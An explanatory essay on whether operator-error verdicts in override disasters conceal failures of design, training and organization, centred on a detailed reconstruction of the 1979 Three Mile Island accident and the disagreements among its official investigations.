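# Do operator-error verdicts in override disasters hide failures of design and organization?

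## What is an operator-error verdict, and why do safety researchers distrust it?

An operator-error verdict is an official or public finding that the main cause of an accident was what the people at the controls did or failed to do. One of the most disputed verdicts concerns Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a valve stuck open and one of the reactors began to lose its cooling water. An automatic emergency system, high pressure injection, started to pump water back in. It would have saved the reactor core, but the operators cut back the flow and the core partly melted.

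Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, said at a press conference two months later that one piece of equipment had failed, that the plant had a planned way of coping with that failure, and that the actual cause of the accident was that the operators had not followed correct procedures. The company said that more alert operators would have made it a trivial event. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that several pieces of equipment had failed, that the design contained a major error, and that the operators had done what at least some experts had said months earlier that operators should do.

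Three Mile Island is an override disaster, meaning an accident in which people switched off, cut back or disobeyed an automatic safety system that would have prevented or limited the harm if left alone or obeyed. Two other accidents are usually cited with it. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators had disabled several protective systems before a reactor exploded in 1986. An airliner collided with a cargo plane over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in 2002 after the airliner's crew had descended against an automatic instruction to climb. Accidents of this kind attract operator-error verdicts more readily than most because the automatic action looks right in hindsight and a person overrode it.

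Such verdicts are common beyond these cases. *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), a review of about sixty years of research on human error, reports that safety-critical industries routinely attribute 50 to 90 percent of their accidents to human failure. The American road safety agency assigns 94 percent of crashes to the driver. People cite these figures to argue for replacing human operators with automation or for stricter rules and punishments.

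### Three claims in one verdict

Someone who attributes an accident to operator error may be making any of three claims: that the accident would not have happened without the operator's action, that the action was unreasonable given what the operator knew at the time, or that the operator deserves blame.

*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes the usual operator-error verdict as claiming both that what people did just before the accident was "unambiguously flawed" and that it led directly to the bad outcome. The book then shows how easily flawed actions and bad outcomes can occur without each other. A doctor can assess and treat a badly injured patient correctly and still lose the patient. A pilot can put the autopilot in the wrong mode, notice some odd indications and recover without anyone else hearing of it.

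The claim that operator error caused an accident is also much weaker than it sounds. Accidents in complex systems typically need several failures at once, each necessary and none sufficient alone. At Three Mile Island, the core would have survived if either the operators had left the pumps running or the valve had closed. Singling out the operators as the cause therefore requires some further reason.

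In a case from Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), a manual for accident investigators, we can assess the causal claim separately from the claim about judgment. A private jet with a fault in its pitch control, the system that raises and lowers the nose, oscillated violently during descent, killing seven passengers who had not fastened their seat belts. The pilots faced charges. They had treated a warning light as a false alarm and had not switched on the seat-belt sign at the start of the descent, as the jet's procedures recommended. Both decisions plausibly contributed to the deaths. But the jet's operator had been flying it with the fault for a long time, no checklist told pilots what to do about the light, and no manual gave the remedy, which was to slow to less than 260 knots. The claim that the pilots misjudged the warning light therefore looks weak,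 even if their response to it helped cause the deaths. The seat-belt sign is harder to assess. Dekker explains that passengers in such jets are often the pilots' employers and want to walk about and hold meetings, so pilots come to see the sign as pointless. This makes the omission easy to understand, but it is less clear that it makes it reasonable.

An action can also be plainly wrong but contribute little to an accident. Perrow's example of the "most blatant operator error" at Three Mile Island is somebody leaving two valves closed after a routine test. By most accounts, this was not an important cause of the accident. Perrow also didn't think it deserved much blame, because the plant had one or two thousand valves and its staff expected to find one or two out of position from time to time.

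Calling an action flawed implies a standard, and Woods and colleagues ask that people state it. One standard they consider is a formal model of the ideal decision, but most dangerous work has no such model. Another is written procedures, but these often fit the work badly. Dekker points to the work-to-rule strike, in which air traffic controllers or customs officials bring everything to a halt by following all the rules. A third standard is whether competent colleagues would have done the same thing in the same situation, which Dekker calls the substitution test. Its advantage is that other crews have sometimes been in the same situation, so the question can sometimes be answered.

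### Normal accidents and "retrospective errors"

Perrow bases his own objection to the verdict on the characteristics of the plant. He calls an accident "normal" when it arises from several failures interacting in unforeseen ways in a complex, tightly coupled system. He holds that such accidents are infrequent but inevitable in these systems, and that better training, equipment and design will not eliminate them.

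The theory rests on two properties, which Perrow's 1981 essay did not yet distinguish but his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) defined separately. Interactive complexity means that components can affect one another outside the normal production sequence, whether or not anyone designed them to. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", so trouble in one directly affects the other. According to a later summary of the theory, *Normal Accidents* gives examples of systems with one property but not the other. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, because someone can stand in for an absent teacher and a department can delay or withdraw a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, so one component's failure causes others to fail, but it lacks the university's unexpected interactions.

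A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. The steam generators in the Babcock and Wilcox design could boil dry in two or three minutes, while Perrow gives 15 and 30 minutes for two other firms' designs. Complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them too little time to find out. Perrow argues that people in that position assume something familiar is happening and act on that assumption. Their training encouraged this, because the industry drilled operators in accidents that the plant's designers had anticipated, usually with a single major cause. It did so because several failures can combine in a nearly limitless number of ways. One supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that the crew knew they were "experiencing something different", but based each decision on "something we knew about".

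Perrow calls most operator errors in normal accidents "retrospective errors", because a decision becomes an error only once somebody understands the accident. He adds that operators presumably depart from their procedures often. Nobody notices the departures that work, credits the operators for them, or revises the procedures, but when a departure fails, investigators hold it against the operators. He writes that "the cards are stacked" in favor of a finding of operator error.

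This is a good argument about how errors get counted. If investigators see only the departures that ended badly, their tallies cannot measure how good operators' judgment generally is. But Perrow offers no count of the departures that ended well, and the argument cannot show that a particular decision, such as cutting back the pumps, was sound. For that he relies on what the instruments showed and what the experts believed at the time. He also accepts that operators make real mistakes, including some operator error among the defining features of a normal accident and adding that it "may be gross".

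He is also suspicious of the motives behind the verdict. Owners and managers, he says, prefer to see an accident as unique, an act of God for which nobody is liable. Failing that, they prefer to see it as "discrete", meaning that one thing broke or one person made a mistake, and somebody can fix it. An operator-error verdict classifies an accident as discrete, so the plant can keep running. Admitting that an accident was normal would mean admitting that there will be another. A verdict can still be true when a manufacturer has an interest in it.

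### The new view

Doubts about operator error are older than Three Mile Island. Read and colleagues trace them to the Second World War, when the American psychologist Alphonse Chapanis investigated a series of B-17 bomber crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat side by side, and pilots busy with a landing were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis fixed a small rubber wheel to one control and a wedge to the other. In 1947 his colleagues Paul Fitts and Richard Jones reviewed 460 "pilot-error" experiences and found similar problems in many cockpits. Redesigning the controls nearly eliminated these errors, which is very strong evidence that the controls were at fault. But deciding to overrule a safety system is a different kind of act from mixing up two handles, so the same conclusion does not automatically apply.

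After 1979 the subject attracted engineers and social scientists as well as psychologists. They met in Maine in 1980 (the "clambake" conference), Bellagio in 1983 and Bad Homburg in 1986. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that researchers should study normal work, because the same habits of mind produce both skill and error. Donald Norman, an American cognitive scientist, classified slips, in which people do something other than what they intended. The British psychologist James Reason described "latent failures", weaknesses that exist in a system long before an operator triggers them, and called operators the "inheritors of system defects". Woods and the anesthesiologist Richard Cook applied these ideas to cockpits, control rooms and operating theaters.

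According to *The 'new view' of human error* (Le Coze, 2022), Dekker coined the term "new view" in the early 2000s, drawing on the work of Rasmussen, Woods and the psychologist Erik Hollnagel. He soon turned against Reason's approach, so the new view was never quite one school. Dekker contrasts it with what he calls the old view, in which systems are basically safe, unreliable people make them unsafe, and managers improve safety by selecting, drilling or disciplining those people, or by automating their work. In the new view, human error is a symptom of deeper trouble in the system, so an investigator who finds it should begin the inquiry there. Systems are not basically safe in this view, because they serve other goals as well as safety, such as punctuality and low cost, and the people who work in them have to create safety as they go.

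Dekker rejects more of the operator-error verdict in some works than in others. In the *Field Guide*, he grants that people "screw up the whole time" but declines to judge them for it, because he wants to know why they did it. This sets aside the claim that the operator is to blame without disputing that the operator's error caused the accident. In *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, he goes further, saying that error does not exist as a separate category of behavior and that looking for the cause of an accident is as odd as looking for the cause of not having one. He adds that none of this is an excuse for pushing blame further up the organization.

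Both versions rest on the principle of local rationality, which holds that what people do makes sense given what they know, what they can see and what they are trying to achieve at the time. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error* (1999), combine the computer scientist Allen Newell's assumption that people use their knowledge to pursue their goals with the economist Herbert Simon's account of the limits on this. People notice only some of the data, have only some of the relevant knowledge, recall only some of what they know, and have goals that conflict. An action can therefore be rational from the person's point of view and still be mistaken.

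Woods and Cook's fullest example is the crash of an airliner at Dryden, Ontario, in 1989. The plane could carry all its passengers or enough fuel to reach its destination, but not both. The captain wanted to leave passengers behind, but the company overruled him and had him refuel at Dryden. Freezing rain began to fall there. He could not shut down the engines, because the auxiliary power unit was broken and the airport had no equipment to restart them, and safety rules forbade de-icing with an engine running. He tried to take off with ice on the wings. The first reaction was to blame the pilot. The official inquiry needed four volumes to describe how the airline, its parent company and the regulator had put him in that position. Woods and Cook say most investigations stop sooner, at the nearest person who "could have acted differently".

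However, Woods and Cook define "rational" by how the situation looked to the person in it, not by any outside standard, so almost any deliberate act by someone who meant no harm will qualify. The Dryden captain's dilemma explains why he tried to take off, but not whether a careful pilot would have refused. Local rationality is hard to dispute as an instruction to investigators to find out how things looked from the cockpit. But using it to defend a particular decision also requires the substitution test, which depends on facts about what other competent people did or would have done.

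Override disasters add a further complication, because the operators' response can be compared with that of the automatic system they overrode. At Three Mile Island, high pressure injection responded correctly without any understanding of the accident, while the operators, who were trying to understand it, perhaps as well as anyone could have with their instruments, did worse. If the critics of operator-error verdicts are right about why, what evidence do such disasters still provide about human judgment?

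## What did the Three Mile Island operators see, and why did they cut the emergency cooling?

The operators cut back high-pressure injection because the gauge they relied on most seemed to show too much water in the reactor. Water was actually escaping through a valve they believed was closed. How far this excuses them depends on how that gauge works and what else they could see over the next two hours.

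### How the reactor holds its water

The reactor that failed, known as TMI-2, was the second of two at the site. It was a pressurized water reactor, in which pumps drive water around a closed circuit called the primary loop. This water picks up heat in the reactor core and transfers it in the steam generators to a separate supply of water, called the feedwater. The feedwater boils, which carries heat away from the reactor and makes the steam that drives the turbine to generate electricity.

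Water in the primary loop leaves the core at roughly 600°F, and it has to stay liquid because liquid water cools the fuel far better than steam does. High pressure keeps it from boiling. TMI-2 normally ran at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), and at that pressure water boils only at nearly 650°F. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, who had chaired President Carter's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, compares this to a pressure cooker.

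A tall tank called the pressurizer, connected to the loop by a pipe at its bottom, keeps the pressure steady. The lower part of the tank holds water and the upper part holds steam. The steam compresses or expands as the water in the loop expands or shrinks, so the pressure changes only gradually. The relief valve on top of the tank opens automatically if the pressure gets too high and lets steam out through a pipe to a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. If the relief valve sticks open, the operators can close a second valve on the same line, the block valve.

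Engineers call a leak from the primary loop a loss-of-coolant accident. When the pressure falls far enough, high pressure injection starts and forces about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The fuel needs this water even after the reactor has shut down. Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of what the reactor produces at full power.

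No instrument at TMI-2 measured how much water was in the core, so the operators inferred it from the water level in the pressurizer. Kemeny states the rule as "If it is high enough, there is enough water." This inference is sound in normal operation, because the rest of the loop is full of liquid and the water has a surface only in the pressurizer. That surface rises when the loop gains water and falls when it loses water. Heating also raises the level, because water expands as it warms, but operators can allow for that. The rule works only while the steam at the top of the pressurizer is the only steam in the system.

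### The first five minutes

The accident began in the polishers, which clean the feedwater and which Kemeny calls "an extremely unimportant part of the system". Early on March 28, 1979, a maintenance crew was trying to clear clogged resin from one of them. Water had leaked into the compressed-air system that works the polishers' valves, probably causing the valves to close suddenly. The same leak had occurred at least twice before at TMI-2. The first feedwater pump stopped 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m.

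Two seconds later, the turbine shut down automatically. With no feedwater to take its heat, the water in the primary loop grew hotter, expanded and squeezed the steam in the pressurizer. The relief valve opened at 2,255 psi. The pressure kept rising, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. All of this was normal for a plant that had lost its turbine. The pressure then fell, reaching 2,205 psi 13 seconds into the accident. The relief valve should have closed at that pressure, but it stuck open.

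Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the control room. Their shift supervisor, William Zewe, was in an office behind them, and he called back the shift foreman, Fred Scheimann, who had been overseeing the work on the polisher. One of the operators noticed that three emergency feedwater pumps had started, as they should have, but he did not notice that a closed valve on each of the two emergency feedwater lines was blocking the water. Perrow considered the closed valves the most blatant operator error of the accident. Each valve had a light showing that it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

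Meanwhile the water in the loop was cooling and shrinking, so the pressurizer level fell. The operators turned on a pump to add water, which was the usual response, and at 48 seconds the level began to rise again. At this point the gauge was a good guide to what was happening, because the pump was adding more water than the relief valve was letting out.

At about a minute and 45 seconds, the steam generators boiled dry. The water in the loop heated up again and expanded, which pushed the pressurizer level higher. The two closed feedwater valves therefore helped raise the reading the operators were about to act on, though they were not an important cause of the accident.

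Just after 4:02 the pressure in the loop dropped sharply and high pressure injection started. The pressurizer level kept climbing. Around 4:05, Frederick shut down one of the two injection pumps and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive", and that he thought the system would soon be solid, meaning completely full of water.

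### Why the gauge rose while the reactor emptied

The operators expected pressure and water level to rise and fall together, as they would in most leaks. If a pipe breaks somewhere else in the loop, water runs out and the level in the pressurizer drops. The steam above it expands, so the pressure drops too.

A leak from the top of the pressurizer works differently because the steam cushion escapes first. As the steam leaves, the pressure at the top of the tank falls and water from the rest of the loop moves up toward the opening, so the water level in the tank rises.

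The drop in pressure then caused a second problem, because water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure is lower. At 1,300 psi it boils at a little under 580°F, and the coolant at TMI-2 was about that hot. The loop reached its boiling point five and a half minutes into the accident, at about 4:06, and steam bubbles began to form in the reactor. At that pressure, steam takes up roughly 15 times as much room as the water it came from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer. The gauge rose again because the pressurizer was filling with water that was needed in the reactor to cool the fuel.

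The operators then made this worse. The pressurizer still looked too full, so they began draining water from the loop through the let-down system, the piping that removes surplus coolant in normal operation. With less water in the loop and hardly any going in, more of the remaining water turned to steam, and the steam kept the pressurizer full.

The President's Commission accepted that leaving the injection pumps running would have saved the core. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the loop's capacity, left through the relief valve and the let-down system. That averages 320 gallons a minute. At full flow the pumps could supply three times that rate, but after Frederick cut them back they supplied less than a third of it. Had the pumps been left running, the pressurizer would presumably have filled to the top and the extra water would have poured out through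 the open valve. The operators were trying to avoid this, but the core would have stayed under water.

Frederick cut the flow at about 4:05, roughly a minute before the loop reached its boiling point. This timing suggests that he was not misled by steam in the reactor, though accounts of the accident often run these stages together. Before the cut, the level had been rising largely because the pumps were putting in more water than was leaving, and because the water was getting hotter. Frederick was therefore probably right that the system was filling up. His mistake was to treat this as the danger, when the system had a hole in it and needed every gallon. The steam came afterward, and it better explains why nobody reversed his decision for so long.

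### What the instruments showed

The operators might have avoided all this if they had known the relief valve was open. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal that opened it, and nothing on the panel showed the valve's actual position. When the signal stopped, the light changed, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

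It is hard to fault the operators for believing the light in the first minute, because it was the indicator for that valve and valves usually close when the signal stops. But the President's Commission found that they relied on the light and did not heed the other indications they had.

One of those indications was the temperature of the pipe leading from the relief valve to the drain tank, which gets hot when steam flows through the valve. Under one of the plant's emergency procedures, a reading of 200°F meant the valve was open. Another required operators to close the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. But the pipe was always hot, because the relief valve or some other valve had been leaking slightly for some time. Zewe testified that he had since found readings of about 198°F in the plant's logs and could remember some just over 200°F. He recalled a reading of around 230°F on the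 morning of the accident, which he put down to heat left over from when the valve had opened, as it was meant to. The plant's records show the temperature reached 285°F.

Zewe's explanation was reasonable at first, because a pipe that has just carried steam takes time to cool. But the valve should have been open for only a few seconds, so his explanation became less plausible the longer the pipe stayed hot. The leak helps to defend the crew, because it explains why a high reading did not alarm them. But it also means that the plant had been running with the pipe well above the temperature at which its own procedure called for closing the block valve. People had become used to ignoring the one instrument that could have contradicted the light. The four men on duty did not decide that night to keep running with the leak, and that earlier decision probably made the warning much less useful.

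Alarms added to the confusion. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the trivial ones to concentrate on the rest. Faust testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the plant, had recognized the danger of too many alarms during the design work but never solved the problem. A computer printed a running list of the alarms, which might have helped the crew work out the sequence of events. But the printer jammed at one point and fell more than an hour and a half behind, a delay equal to most of the time the relief valve was open.

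The panel also had no display to show that the coolant was boiling. It showed pressure and temperature separately, so operators had to compare the temperature with the boiling point at that pressure themselves. The President's Commission gives this as an example of information that the control room did not present clearly enough. The criticism seems fair, since a machine could easily have made the comparison. But both readings were available, and the relation between pressure and boiling point is the main principle on which the reactor works. Four licensed operators still did not make the connection, which suggests that their training was at fault as well as the panel.

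The control room also had more basic faults. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, where the operators could not see them from their normal positions. Several instruments went off scale during the accident because their designers had not intended them to track one. Burns and Roe had never systematically assessed how the control room would work in a serious accident. After an incident at TMI-2 in April 1978, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility did nothing to correct it. The President's Commission accepted that the room might have been adequate for normal operation, but judged that a few fairly cheap changes would have made the accident much easier to manage.

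### What the operators had learned to fear

Frederick's worry about a solid system came from his training. While there is steam in the pressurizer, the pressure changes slowly when operators add water or let it warm up. Once the steam has gone, even a small change in volume or temperature can change the pressure abruptly, because water barely compresses. This makes the plant hard to control and may damage it, so instructors taught operators to keep the pressurizer from filling. The President's Commission describes the operators as "conditioned" to maintain a specified level.

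This is good advice in everyday operation, but it becomes dangerous during a leak, when overfilling the system may damage pipes or valves and underfilling it can melt the fuel. A crew that understood this would have accepted the smaller risk of overfilling, but these operators do not seem to have compared the two. For more than four hours they worried about having too much water and did not realize that the core might be uncovered.

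The utility, Metropolitan Edison, and Babcock and Wilcox had trained all four operators, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed them. The President's Commission thought that their training might have been adequate for normal conditions, but that it included too little on serious accidents and left even the senior operators without the depth of understanding they needed. The crew said afterward that they had never encountered this combination of events, either while running the plant or on a simulator.

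The written procedures were little help. The procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not mention that the plant would be having a loss-of-coolant accident until somebody closed the block valve, so an operator could follow it without realizing that emergency cooling had become essential. The procedures for loss-of-coolant accidents and for operating the pressurizer were also inadequate, and the President's Commission found that operators could read the relevant procedures in a way that led to the wrong actions they took.

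Babcock and Wilcox had blamed the crew for not following correct procedures. That charge is much weaker if the procedures could reasonably be read as supporting the cut in injection. The operators could still be faulted for lacking understanding, although some of that fault would lie with the people who trained them.

These gaps existed partly because regulators and designers had concentrated on a different accident. In licensing reviews, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly considered large breaks, in which a big pipe bursts and the loop empties quickly. Operators have little time to act in such a break, so automatic systems have to deal with it. A small leak develops over hours, which gives operators time to intervene and make things better or worse. Nobody had given much thought to what they would need to see and know while they did so. The industry had already had a warning in 1977,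 when a crew at the Davis-Besse plant interfered with high pressure injection in similar circumstances.

### The signs they discounted

The case against the operators rests on how many other signs of a leak they had, and for how long. The first sign appeared after injection started but before Frederick touched the pumps, when the pressure in the loop kept falling while the temperature stayed constant. If the loop had been filling up, the pressure should have recovered. Investigators thought the crew should have recognized from this pattern alone that they were losing coolant. Frederick had two gauges that supported opposite conclusions, and he acted on the one his training had emphasized.

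He had perhaps two and a half minutes to decide, with dozens of alarms sounding. A wrong choice in those conditions is easier to excuse than a failure to reconsider it later. But eight minutes into the accident, somebody discovered that the steam generators were getting no emergency feedwater. Faust checked the lights, found the two closed valves and opened them, and water rushed in. Investigators never established whether the valves had stayed closed since the routine test two days earlier or somebody had closed them again by mistake. The discovery distracted the operators from their main problem, and may also have led them to think they had found what was wrong.

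At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Steam and water from the relief valve were overflowing the drain tank. Four minutes later, the pressure in the tank burst its rupture disc, a plate designed to break before the tank explodes, and more water, slightly radioactive, ran into the sump. At 4:20, instruments outside the fuel counted more neutrons than normal, another effect of steam displacing the water in the core. The temperature and pressure in the containment building rose quickly, so the operators turned on its cooling equipment and fans.

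At about this time, Frederick took a call from the auxiliary building, next to the containment building. An instrument there showed more than six feet of water in the containment building's sump. He checked the control room computer and got the same figure. He did not know where the water was coming from, and he recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid moving possibly radioactive water out of the containment building. The pumps stopped at about 4:39, by which time they may have sent as much as 8,000 gallons to the auxiliary building.

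Turning off those pumps was a careful decision that shows Frederick took the water seriously, but it is also the strongest evidence against the crew's handling of the accident. They could have seen that the reactor needed water just by suspecting that the water on the floor was coming out of it, without working out that the relief valve was stuck or distrusting its indicator light. A valve that had opened for a few seconds could explain a hot pipe, but hardly six feet of water and a burst disc. Other pipes in a containment building can leak, so the conclusion was not certain. Still, with the pressure in the loop so low, a leak from the reactor was the obvious thing to worry about, and the consequences of missing one were very serious.

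Others who arrived also failed to recognize the leak at first. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support at TMI-2, reached the control room at about 4:45, having been told to expect an ordinary shutdown of the turbine and reactor. He testified that he had "never seen pressurizer level go high and peg in the high range" while the pressure was low, and that the two had always behaved consistently. This combination was a sign of the leak, but Kunder did not realize it. The President's Commission found that managers and engineers also had difficulty analyzing events, and that there were long delays even after they took charge. This makes it less likely that the four men on duty were unusually slow. The evidence is not fully independent, though, because newcomers to a control room tend to start from what the crew tells them.

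Shortly after 5:00, the four large pumps that drive water around the primary loop began to shake violently. They were pumping a mixture of water and steam, another sign that the coolant was boiling. The operators feared that the vibration would wreck the pumps or the piping, so they turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the other two 27 minutes later, as their training required. The moving mixture had still carried some heat away from the fuel, and now nothing was forcing it through the core. By about 6:00, at least a few of the metal tubes that hold the fuel had burst, and radiation alarms were sounding in the containment building. By 6:15, the water had dropped below the top of the core.

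The operators stopped the leak at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, by closing the block valve. How they came to close it is disputed. Shortly after 6:00, Kunder joined a telephone call with two managers from the utility and Leland Rogers, the Babcock and Wilcox representative at the site. Rogers recalled asking whether the block valve was shut. Kunder did not know and sent somebody to check, and the answer was yes. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and also that he and his colleagues closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

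On any of these accounts, the crew could have closed the valve without understanding the accident. They could have tried it at any point in the previous two hours as a simple test of whether the light was right, and the procedure for a hot discharge pipe called for it. Somebody new may have prompted the closure, which suggests that the original crew had stopped questioning their belief about the valve.

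Pressure in the loop began to rise after the operators closed the block valve, but the reactor was still short of water, and they did not restore high pressure injection for almost another hour. By 6:48, up to two-thirds of the 12-foot-high core may have been uncovered. Later calculations put the temperature in parts of it at 3,500 to 4,000°F or more. The operators turned the injection pumps back on at about 7:20 and left them at full flow for only 18 minutes. The relief valve's light cannot explain this delay, because the leak had stopped and radiation readings throughout the plant were climbing. The pressurizer level may still have misled them, but no one has established why they waited.

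## Why did investigations of Three Mile Island disagree about operator error?

Most investigators of Three Mile Island agreed that the core would have survived if the operators had left high pressure injection running. They disagreed about whether this explained the accident and whether the plant's equipment and procedures had given the operators a fair chance.

Within seven weeks of the accident, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its head of reactor regulation had publicly cited human error, although the agency was still evaluating the causes, according to the congressional auditors' report *NRC's Operator Licensing Program* (1979). In August 1979 the NRC's inspectors published their own investigation, NUREG-0600. NZPA-Reuter's *Human error main cause of accident at Three Mile Island* reported that the inspectors attributed the accident to many factors but most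 of all to human error. The President's Commission, which had twelve members and six months to work, reported at the end of October.

The NRC also set up a Special Inquiry Group, usually called the Rogovin inquiry after the lawyer who led it. The group was asked to find out what had happened and why, and to assess the actions of the utility's and the NRC's staff before and during the accident. The NRC hired the Essex Corporation to help the group. Essex specialized in human factors engineering, which fits equipment, procedures and training to the people who use them. *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980) reports the firm's findings.

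A Senate subcommittee chose to take longer than the President's Commission and reported in 1980. Alan Simpson, its senior Republican, said at an earlier hearing that the subcommittee's review had so far confirmed many of the Commission's findings (U.S. Congress, *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident*, 1980). He also said that human factors had played an "extraordinary and significant part" in the accident and in how the utility and the NRC responded.

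| Verdict | Ordered by | What they examined | On the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babcock and Wilcox, spring 1979 | The company itself | The failure of its own reactor | Not following correct procedures was the actual cause |
| NRC inspectors, August 1979 | The NRC | The course of the accident and the utility's performance | Without their interference, core damage would "most likely" not have happened |
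| President's Commission, October 1979 | President Carter | The accident, the utility, its suppliers and the NRC | Their "inappropriate" action was "the major factor", but not a fundamental cause |
| Malone and colleagues, January 1980 | The NRC, for the Rogovin inquiry | Control room, procedures and training, over the first 150 minutes | Their errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" |

### Agreement about the pumps

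The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been "a relatively insignificant incident" if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. Even Malone and colleagues, who did most to defend the crew, thought it would be "difficult to question" that operator error was a significant cause.

But the same kind of argument applies to the control panel. Patrick Haggerty, a member of the President's Commission, told Congress that "it would have been impossible to have that accident" if the operators had had a clear display of pressure and temperature in the reactor's cooling system. The inspectors' reasoning for calling operator error the cause would therefore also make the missing display the cause.

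Haggerty's claim is less secure, though. Whether the pumps could have kept the core covered is a question of physics, but Haggerty's claim depends on a prediction about whether a better panel would have changed the minds of operators who had already discounted a hot discharge pipe and six feet of water in the sump. "Impossible" seems too strong, but a display showing that the coolant was boiling would have contradicted what they believed about the plant much more directly than the pipe did.

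The investigators disagreed about whether the emergency procedures were adequate. The inspectors judged the equipment and procedures "adequate to have prevented the serious consequences of the accident" if the operators had let them work as planned. The President's Commission called the procedures "at least very confusing", and Malone and colleagues called them "grossly deficient" as a guide to diagnosing the stuck relief valve or deciding when to override injection.

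Part of this disagreement is about what makes procedures "adequate". A crew that had identified the accident and followed the right procedure would have saved the core. But operators first have to choose a procedure, and Malone and colleagues found that it was unclear which procedures applied to which situations. The inspectors' standard therefore seems too low, because emergency procedures are not much use if they work only for people who have already diagnosed the emergency.

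The inspectors also reported evidence against their own emphasis on operator error. They blamed the cut in injection on an "unwarranted" mind set, in which operators tried to avoid overfilling the reactor "at almost any cost". But they added that operators at other plants had reacted similarly in milder accidents and that the NRC had ordered retraining for operators throughout the country, so the problem was not limited to the four operators involved.

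### What the President's Commission meant by "the major factor"

Perrow complained that the President's Commission had chiefly blamed the operators. One sentence in its report supports him, in which the Commission called inappropriate action by the operators "the major factor" in turning an incident into a serious accident.

The rest of the passage makes his complaint hard to defend. The President's Commission began by noting that other investigators had called operator error the fundamental cause. It agreed with them about the pumps but said this "does not speak to the fundamental causes of the accident". It then described poor training, confusing procedures, warnings nobody had passed on to operators, and a badly designed control room. It attributed these shortcomings to the utility, equipment suppliers and the NRC, and none to the crew.

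The two statements are consistent because they answer different questions. A minor incident became a serious accident because the operators cut the cooling, and they did so largely because other people had prepared and equipped them badly. The Commission wrote that an accident like this one was eventually inevitable "whether or not operator error 'explains' this particular case". It did not think it had to decide whether operator error explained the accident to say what needed fixing.

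But Perrow was not the only one who read the report as a judgment about people. At the hearing the day after it came out, Senator Gary Hart summarized its message as "the equipment is fine; it is just the people running it that are flawed", and called this small comfort. Paul Marks, a physician on the Commission, told the same hearing that the equipment had generally worked as designed and that the greatest concern should be "personnel programs and practices". But he meant personnel at almost every level, including managers who had disregarded earlier warnings and regulators who had set no minimum education for operators. He compared the situation to letting a poorly trained surgeon operate in a badly maintained operating room, for which most people would hold the hospital responsible.

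Perrow mainly disagreed with the Commission about why an accident was "inevitable", a word both used. The Commission thought the deficiencies it listed made an accident inevitable, and it recommended ways to correct them. Perrow thought a plant of this kind would eventually have such an accident even with better training and design, so he considered the Commission too hopeful about what its corrections could achieve. This objection is more serious than the charge that the Commission was unfair to the operators.

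### The defense of the crew

The Essex team went furthest in shifting blame away from the control room staff. They built a full-scale mockup of the consoles from 280 photographs and had the crew on duty that morning walk through what they had done. They also evaluated the control room using methods the military used to test its own systems.

Investigators found that the panels for the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the feedwater side of the plant failed to meet 91 percent of the applicable criteria for displays. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. The operators had made 800 changes to the labels.

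These figures show that the control room was bad, but not how much each fault contributed to the decision to cut the pumps. The pressurizer gauge misled the operators even though it was working. The team's evidence on training is more relevant to that decision. Operators spent only 5 percent of their training time on simulators, although the team considered simulation the best way to learn diagnosis. The utility's training fully met government standards, so if it was as poor as the team thought, the NRC's standards were poor too.

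Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors were "not due to operator deficiencies" but to faults in equipment, information, procedures and training. They also found that training had failed to give the operators the skills to diagnose the accident. The operators therefore lacked an essential skill, but the team blamed the people who trained them. That is fair as a judgment about blame, because operators do not design their own courses. But it is a little misleading as a description of what went wrong in the control room, because someone could accept every finding in the study and still say that the crew was not able to do its job.

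The team declared itself "in full agreement" with the President's Commission and quoted its conclusion, including the words about the major factor. But it replaced with an ellipsis the sentence in which the Commission attributed the shortcomings to the utility, the suppliers and the NRC. The omission probably was not meant to protect the NRC, which was paying for the study, since the same summary accuses the NRC and the industry of having "virtually ignored concerns for human error".

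### Who had an interest in which answer

Babcock and Wilcox sold reactors and had helped to train the operators. The NRC had licensed both the plant and the crew, so inspectors who judged the equipment and procedures adequate were also defending their own agency's earlier approval of them. Time's *Human error is to blame* observed that the inspectors' report would comfort the people who designed and built reactors. The NRC had less to gain from blaming operators it had licensed, but it could discipline the utility that employed them, and it issued a notice of violation after the investigation. According to *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by the local activist group Three Mile Island Alert, the utility denied all the charges but agreed to pay a fine of $155,000, the legal maximum.

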